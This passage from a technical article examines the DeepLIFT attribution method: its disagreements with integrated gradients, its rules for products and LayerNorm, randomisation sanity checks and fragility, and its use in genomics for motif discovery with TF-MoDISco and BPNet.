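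DeepLIFT and integrated gradients behaved very similarly except on the LSTM, and Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients for other networks. Removing features one at a time was better at identifying the few most important features, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of larger groups. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The shallow review classifier was so close to linear that every method produced the same attributions.

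So the error from multiplying separate averages seems to be small in many ordinary networks. But agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. For example, both give one input all the credit on the min network in the previous section.

### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT on principle. They argue that two networks which give the same output for every input should get the same scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Their counterexample is

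f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

When x₁ is at least 1, the two formulas are identical. When x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0.

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). In f, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂. In g, the inner ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer sum and the outer output both rise from 0 to 1, so that multiplier is 1. The scores in g are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

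Integrated gradients follows the inputs (3α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until α = 1/2, and after that the derivatives are 1 and −1. They average 1/2 and −1/2 over the whole path, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Rescale gives a different answer for g because the outer sum falls to −1/3 before it rises, and Rescale's ratio uses only the endpoints.

RevealCancel happens to agree with integrated gradients here. In f, the outer sum starts at −1 and has terms of 3 and −1. In g, it starts at 0 and has terms of 2 and −1. In both, the positive term raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, for an average of 1.5. The negative term changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, for an average of −0.5.

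| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| ε-LRP | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

ε-LRP is consistent because it equals gradient×input on these networks, although the version of LRP that Sundararajan and colleagues tested did give different scores for f and g.

Despite one agreement, RevealCancel can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), it gives x₁ a score of 2.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. Suppose a separate linear neuron first computes u = x₁ − x₂ and feeds it into the ReLU neuron with a weight of 1. The function is unchanged, but the ReLU neuron now receives a single term, 2, so RevealCancel has no positive and negative terms to separate, and the scores become 3 and −1.

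This matters, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and explanations shouldn't change for that reason. One could reply that a method for explaining a network's internal computation ought to depend on that computation. That reply is somewhat convincing for f and g, which compute their output in different steps, but hardly at all for a neuron that only passes a number along.

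Shapley values are also invariant, because they depend only on the function, but they divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

### When a network multiplies activations

DeepLIFT's failure on the LSTM is more serious, because the scores lose their correct total. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with

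h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

At (3, 2), both factors are 2, so h = 4, and Δh = 4 with a zero reference. DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but not products. If a program uses the ordinary gradient for the product instead, each factor's multiplier is the other factor's value, 2. The scores are then 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂, which sum to 8, twice Δh.

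The repair is to expand the change in a product y = ab:

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb.

The first two terms each belong to one factor. The joint term ΔaΔb exists only because both factors changed, so each factor gets half of it. The multiplier for a becomes b⁰ + ½Δb, the midpoint between b's reference and actual values. In the example this midpoint is 1, so x₁ and x₂ score 2 each, which gives the correct total of 4. Integrated gradients gives the same total but divides it into 2.67 and 1.33.

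Kakati and Puhan use this rule in MambaLIFT, their method for VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions and carries a running memory along each scan. They extend the rule to products of three factors, where each factor gets a third of the term in which all three change. They also derive a rule for LayerNorm, which rescales a set of activations using their mean and variance.

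They tested MambaLIFT on 1,000 held-out ImageNet images by replacing pixels in steps of 10%, once with the highest-scoring pixels first and once with the lowest-scoring first. The larger the gap between the two resulting curves, the better the ranking. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, the gaps were:

| Method | VMamba-T (small) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
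| MambaLRP, a version of LRP for these models | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, same references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 |

With pixels replaced by a blurred version of the image, MambaLIFT still beat integrated gradients, but its lead over MambaLRP mostly disappeared. In statistical tests, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the small model and equivalent to it on the larger one.

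Much of MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients comes from a rule, borrowed from LRP, that gives extra weight in convolutions to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's overall change. On a separate set of images, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with the rule and 2.79 without it, compared with 2.52 for integrated gradients.

The scores in MambaLIFT add up almost perfectly, but Kakati and Puhan show that the individual pixel scores can still depend heavily on the reference. Changing the reference from the average colour to black left the total almost the same (8.94 and 8.93), but the rank correlation between the two sets of pixel scores was only 0.11.

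They also tested the scores of internal mechanisms by resetting one mechanism in one block to its reference value, leaving the other computations in place, and measuring how far the logit fell. The rank correlation between score and effect was 0.29 to 0.39 for the pathway that feeds image content into the scan, and slightly negative for the running memory. With random-noise references, the memory received 30% of the total credit, but removing it throughout the network raised the logit by 29% of that total. Scores and effects agreed when the reference was almost identical to the input, which suggests that the mismatch comes from interactions that large changes trigger.

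### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain products, because their attention layers compute weights from the input and multiply them by other activations. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, applied DeepLIFT to BERT, an early transformer, after fine-tuning it to find answers in a paragraph. They had to rewrite DeepLIFT's backward pass because PyTorch's standard mechanism didn't support modules as complex as BERT's.

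For a question about when Beyoncé became popular, separators and punctuation scored high in the early layers, while the words of the answer, "late 1990s", scored high at the final output. This is only an illustration, because the study didn't measure whether the scores predicted the model's behaviour.

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, note that nobody had generalised RevealCancel to transformers and argue that it understates influences that cancel. Their example is ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and Rescale gives both features a score of 0. RevealCancel gives 0.45 and −0.45, although x₂ suppresses an output that would otherwise be 0.9. They estimate that gradient-based methods,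 in which they include Rescale, miss such conflicts in 49% of neurons in fully connected networks. Their alternative, CAFE, keeps positive and negative influences separate, and they tested it on transformers for tabular data.

The product and LayerNorm rules in MambaLIFT cover two operations that transformers also use, but Kakati and Puhan tested them only on VMamba.

### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

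A more basic requirement is that an explanation should change when the network does. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and recomputing the scores. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) applied the check to methods that modify backpropagation, using 200 ImageNet images and two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

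DeepLIFT's scores changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the network's later layers. The maps from the other modified backpropagation methods, including guided backpropagation and the common versions of LRP that favour positive contributions, barely changed. Those methods also produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. With one version of LRP, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were nearly indistinguishable. The basic LRP rule also passed the randomisation test, but Sixt and colleagues class it as a gradient method because it equals gradient×input in ReLU networks.

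This happens because the backward pass multiplies matrices, one for each layer. A rule that keeps only positive contributions produces matrices with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector towards the same direction. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1) into (0.4, 0.6). After five multiplications, both vectors are within 0.001 of (0.5, 0.5). The last layers therefore have little effect on the map beyond its overall scale.

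DeepLIFT avoids converging to a single direction because it keeps negative weights, which turn positive relevance into negative relevance and back. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing from DeepLIFT by using only positive weights to pass on positive relevance and only negative weights to pass on negative relevance. As predicted, the altered version converged to a single direction like the other methods, although numerical instability made the measurement unreliable in the first layers of ResNet-50.

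Passing this test rules out one serious defect in DeepLIFT, but it doesn't show that the credit goes to the right features. Gradient×input also passes, even though it gives both inputs a score of 0 in the saturation example. A map that fails the test may still be useful. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features may be enough to explain how a network detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

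### Limits that no attribution method escapes

Some failures come from giving each feature a single number. Take min(i₁, i₂) at (5, 3), where the output is 3. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 3, so each should score 3. But setting both to 0 also lowers it by 3, so the scores should sum to 3, which is impossible if each is 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale, ε-LRP, integrated gradients and gradient×input can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

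*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a broader impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues. According to the survey's summary, no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep. For example, the Rescale rule gives up implementation invariance for speed.

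Scores can also be fragile. Sarpong and Commey report that an adversary can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. DeepLIFT's scores can shift abruptly even for a single neuron. With a zero reference, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.01) outputs 0 at (5, 5), and Rescale scores both inputs 0. At (5.02, 5) the output is only 0.01, but the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.5, so the scores are 2.51 and −2.5, which still sum to the output. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the example has only one nonlinearity.

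Ordinary variation can make explanations unstable even without an adversary. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations change under slight noise, duplicated features, retraining and gradual shifts in the data. On brain recordings, motion-sensor data, electricity demand and photographs, gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable. The paper singles out SHAP and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT probably shares the problem where it closely tracks integrated gradients, but this is inferred from the methods' similarity rather than measured.

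## What has DeepLIFT shown in genomics?

DeepLIFT comes from a genomics laboratory, and analysing DNA remains one of its main uses. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to DNA, and each one recognises short patterns of letters, or motifs. GATA1, for example, binds to GATAA and GATTA. These patterns also occur in many places where the protein doesn't bind, so a list of motifs is not enough to predict binding. Biologists therefore train networks on laboratory measurements to predict binding or gene activity from the whole surrounding sequence, and then want to know which letters drove a prediction.

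The network takes DNA as input through four channels, one per letter. At each position, the channel for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0).

The obvious way to find the important letters is in-silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter to each of the other three and reruns the network. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, instead used DeepLIFT, which needs one backward pass per sequence and reference. Their sequences were 145 letters long, so mutagenesis would have taken 435 forward passes per sequence, or 12 million for the 4 million letters they scored. They also chose DeepLIFT because sometimes either of two neighbouring motifs is enough to drive a gene, and mutating one letter at a time then makes both look unimportant, as in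 the saturation example.

### A test with planted motifs

Nobody knows the correct scores for real DNA, so Shrikumar and colleagues used simulated DNA in their 2017 paper. They generated random sequences of 200 letters, with A and T at 30% each and C and G at 20% each. They then inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to predict separately whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1 and whether it contained TAL1.

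For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores over the letters of each match. Good scores for TAL1 should behave as follows, and those for GATA1 should mirror them:

- high on the TAL1 question
- low on the GATA1 question
- higher for closer matches to the motif
- high on the "both" question
- higher still on the "both" question when the sequence also contains GATA1.

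All the methods used the background letter frequencies as their reference. This included gradient×input, whose implicit reference is normally all zeros, and guided backpropagation, which normally has no reference.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | credited TAL1 on the GATA1 question; gave no extra credit when both motifs were present |
| Gradient×input | jumped suddenly at a certain match strength, then barely rose; sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" question |
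| Integrated gradients | sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" question |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" question |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | no misses, but more noise |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel on the fully connected layer only | corrected the misses with less noise |

A "miss" means that a strong TAL1 match got a total score of zero or less even though the sequence contained both motifs. Detecting both motifs is similar to the min network's task, in which Rescale gives one input all the credit. This probably explains why RevealCancel helps in the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence for the two motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues think Rescale reduced the noise in the convolutional layers because it ignores partial matches.

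The RevealCancel scores also fell into tiers because, when a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, the score was split among them. A lower score for one copy therefore didn't mean it was a worse match. The test supports the mixed rule for this kind of problem, but it used one small network, and Shrikumar and colleagues judged most of the desired behaviour from scatter plots.

### What to compare a DNA sequence with

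A reference made of background letter frequencies has the values (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) at every position, so the scores measure the effect of having a particular letter rather than an average mixture.

Shuffled copies of the sequence are now a common alternative. Most studies use a dinucleotide shuffle, which keeps the number of each adjacent pair of letters. As *UniChrom* (2026) explains, this preserves local composition but breaks up motifs. The scores therefore measure the effect of the order of the letters rather than of a high G and C content alone. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) used 20 shuffles per sequence, while *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) used 100.

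The third common reference is zero in all four channels. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* describes this as a sequence of unknown letters. The scores then measure the effect of having a letter rather than no letter.

A reference can also come from a comparison group. In *DARDN*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what distinguishes sites where the protein CTCF binds only in cancer cells from sites where it binds in most cell types. As the reference, they used the average letter frequencies at each position across the second group, so the scores measured departures from a typical site in that group. For one leukaemia, the motif of the protein RBPJ ranked third of 32 motifs in one setting and seventh of 264 in another. This fits their earlier work linking RBPJ to this leukaemia, but the result is less convincing because they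 had also used RBPJ's motif to choose the network's filter sizes.

There is little evidence on how much the choice of reference matters. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) used all zeros for BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding, because the resulting scores correlated best with in-silico mutagenesis. That criterion is sensible for predicting the effect of single mutations, but it is less suitable where motifs are redundant, because mutagenesis fails there.

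### Artefacts of the four channels

With most references, the input differs from the reference even in the channels for letters that are absent. Suppose the letter is A, the reference is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and the multipliers for A, C, G and T are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Channel | Actual | Reference | Δ | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
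| G | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.3 |

The score for this position is the sum, 1.5. Keeping only the A channel would give 1.4, and the scores would no longer add up to the change in the output.

Another artefact comes from training. In real DNA, the four channels at a position always sum to 1, so the training data don't constrain how the network behaves when the sum is different. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* points out that this can add the same random component to the gradients of all four channels, which makes the scores noisy.

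Whether such a shift affects DeepLIFT depends on the reference. Adding 5 to every multiplier in the table leaves the total at 1.5, because the four differences sum to zero. With an all-zeros reference, the differences sum to 1, so the score would rise by 5. The network's behaviour on an all-zeros input is also arbitrary, because the channels don't sum to 1. They do sum to 1 in a reference made of letter frequencies, but of the three references, only shuffled copies of the input are sequences that could exist.

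### From scores to motifs

Scores for thousands of sequences are hard to read one by one. Inspecting the network's filters is no easier, because a network often spreads one pattern over several of them. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that builds motifs from the scores instead. It works in four steps:

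1. Add up the scores in a sliding window, and keep the windows whose totals stand out from those on shuffled sequences or from a fitted noise distribution.
2. Take the strongest window, extend it on both sides, discard windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeat. The resulting stretches are called seqlets.
3. Measure how similar the seqlets are to one another, and cluster them.
4. Align the seqlets in each cluster and average them into a motif.

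In the third step, correlation can be higher between score tracks that agree at fewer positions. For example, the track (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) has a correlation of 0.98 with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches it at only one position, but 0.87 with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches it at six. The program therefore uses a different similarity measure for its final comparisons.

TF-MoDISco works better when it is also given "hypothetical" scores, which estimate what each absent letter would score if it were present. The calculation keeps the current multipliers and changes only the differences from the reference. In the example above, C would have differences of −0.3, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.3, so its hypothetical score is −0.6 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for G and −1.5 for T. These scores are approximations, because a real mutation would also change the multipliers.

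### BPNet and its laboratory test

Avsec and colleagues trained BPNet on the binding of four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse embryonic stem cells. The network takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts how the binding signal is distributed along them, letter by letter, on each strand.

Avsec and colleagues' model has 2,000 outputs per protein, but DeepLIFT explains one output at a time. They therefore combined the 2,000 logits into one weighted sum, using the predicted probabilities as fixed weights, and applied DeepLIFT to that sum. This takes one backward pass instead of 2,000, because the sum's scores equal the individual logits' scores added together with the same weights.

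From these scores, TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in about 148,000 bound regions. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these overlapped known repeats, chiefly the remains of virus-like elements that had copied themselves around the genome. Because the copies are almost identical, counting their letters gives a long, nearly fixed sequence. Averaging the DeepLIFT scores instead picked out the short stretches that mattered for predicting binding. Avsec and colleagues chose 11 representative motifs by hand from the other 33 and located 241,005 instances of them.

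They compared this map with data from an earlier experiment that depleted cells of Oct4 or Sox2. More of BPNet's top-ranked motif instances than of MEME's or HOMER's overlapped regions where DNA accessibility changed. MEME and HOMER are standard programs that rely on letter patterns alone.

The scores also pointed to a new pattern around Nanog motifs, where the contributions rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. The letter frequencies didn't show this pattern. But the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and the strength of Nanog binding in the raw data both had the same period, so the pattern is not just an artefact of DeepLIFT.

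As a direct test, Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR in living cells to edit a region with one Sox2 motif and one Nanog motif. They changed two DNA letters in one motif or the other.

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | lost at the motif | almost gone nearby, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | no noticeable change | lost at the motif, reduced around it |

BPNet had predicted all four results, including the one-way dependence of Nanog on Sox2. The experiment confirms that the motifs in this region matter to the cell, but it covers only one region. It also tests the whole pipeline more than DeepLIFT, because the prediction of one-way dependence came mainly from inserting and removing motifs and rerunning the network.

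### A recent case: Hippo signalling

Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, 2025) applied the same approach to the Hippo pathway, a set of signals that helps determine which cells of an early mouse embryo form its outer layer. The pathway acts through YAP1, a protein that attaches to DNA through another protein, TEAD4. They trained BPNet on the binding of five proteins and computed DeepLIFT scores against shuffled sequences. The motif of a third protein, TFAP2C, contributed strongly to the predictions for YAP1.

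They tested this on an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity. In each of its two motifs, one for TEAD4 and one for TFAP2C, they mutated the two letters that contributed most to the prediction. Mutating either motif strongly reduced the enhancer's activity, and mutating both almost abolished it. This comes closer to testing the scores than the BPNet experiment did, because the scores determined which letters to change.

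DeepLIFT scores also helped locate a motif made of two TEAD4 sites a fixed distance apart. Standard software could find the motif with the right settings, but many of the instances it located showed no sign of TEAD4 binding, while those located with DeepLIFT scores consistently showed signs of binding.

However, a change in predicted binding may not match the change in an enhancer's activity. When Dalal and colleagues replaced a single TEAD4 site in one enhancer with a weak double site, BPNet predicted less binding, yet the enhancer became about 1.9 times as active. A strong double site raised predicted binding and increased activity more than eightfold. DeepLIFT can explain only what the network predicts, which here was binding.

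### Agreement with a reporter assay

Movva and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with Sharpr scores, another way of estimating each DNA letter's effect. They trained their network, MPRA-DragoNN, on data from a reporter assay, which places pieces of DNA next to a test gene and measures how active the gene becomes. The assay covered 15,720 regions with about 487,000 overlapping pieces. Because neighbouring pieces differ by only a few letters at each end, the assay's creators could calculate Sharpr scores without a neural network.

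Movva and colleagues averaged both kinds of score within each of about 328,000 matches to known motifs and tested which averages were higher than those of shuffled motifs. At least one method picked out 51,730 matches, and both picked out 10,556 of these (20%), four times the overlap expected by chance. The two scores had a correlation of 0.43 across all the matches. When they averaged the scores over all the matches to each motif (a mean of about 170 per motif), the correlation rose to 0.86.

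Because both methods started from the same measurements, an error in the assay could lead both to the same wrong letters. Their agreement shows that the network and DeepLIFT together recovered a signal that a different analysis also finds in the data, but not that the signal reflects what happens in a living cell. The disagreements are harder to interpret, since they could come from noise, the network or either scoring method. The network was only moderately accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the measurements, compared with 0.40 between repeats of the assay.

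Other data provide a more independent check. More than 30% of the letters in the highest-scoring group fell inside binding sites that another program predicted from the DNA's accessibility and chemical marks. The scores also matched known biology. The motif of HNF4, a protein important in liver development, scored high in liver cancer cells but not in blood cancer cells, and the GATA1 motif showed the reverse.

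### Current models and in-silico mutagenesis

DeepLIFT is still used with recent sequence models, often as DeepSHAP, which averages over references. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is. One common experiment measures accessibility with Tn5, an enzyme that cuts accessible DNA but cuts some sequences more readily than others. The network predicts the total number of cuts in a region and their exact positions. The attribution scores for the total highlighted known motifs, while many of the scores for the positions matched the enzyme's sequence preferences.

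The scores showed that the network was partly modelling the experiment, so anyone who read them as biology would have been misled. Pampari and colleagues then trained a separate network on the enzyme's sequence preferences so that the main network could learn the remaining signal. They used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco again to check that the separate network had not learned any real motifs.

*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) used ChromBPNet models for 189 cell types. To switch off a motif in one of these models, the researchers replaced each letter in the motif with the letter whose hypothetical DeepLIFT score was closest to zero. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) used DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references for one accessibility model and in-silico mutagenesis for Enformer, a much larger network.

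DeepLIFT's lower computational demands still favour it for scoring whole genomes, and *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* gives this as its reason for choosing DeepSHAP. But running the network on a mutated sequence directly gives its prediction for that particular mutation. Movva and colleagues therefore switched to mutagenesis to predict the effects of genetic variants. They correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 32 of 40 variants that had shown significant effects in a separate experiment.

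Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023), in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, used mutagenesis to design DNA and DeepSHAP to understand the result. They started with random 500-letter sequences, tried every single-letter change, kept the best one and repeated this 10 to 15 times. Of 13 designs they put into fruit flies, 10 were active in the intended brain cells. DeepSHAP scores showed that early changes tended to destroy sites for proteins that repress genes, while later ones built up sites for proteins that activate them.

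These studies don't establish whether DeepLIFT or mutagenesis gives better scores. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* computed both for a liver model but reports checking only the mutagenesis scores against laboratory mutations of six enhancers. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT with integrated gradients and other gradient-based methods, but not with mutagenesis. Its networks also take people's genetic variants as input, not continuous DNA sequence. A fair comparison would have to include redundant motifs, where the two methods should disagree, and test them by mutating them in the laboratory, both separately and together.
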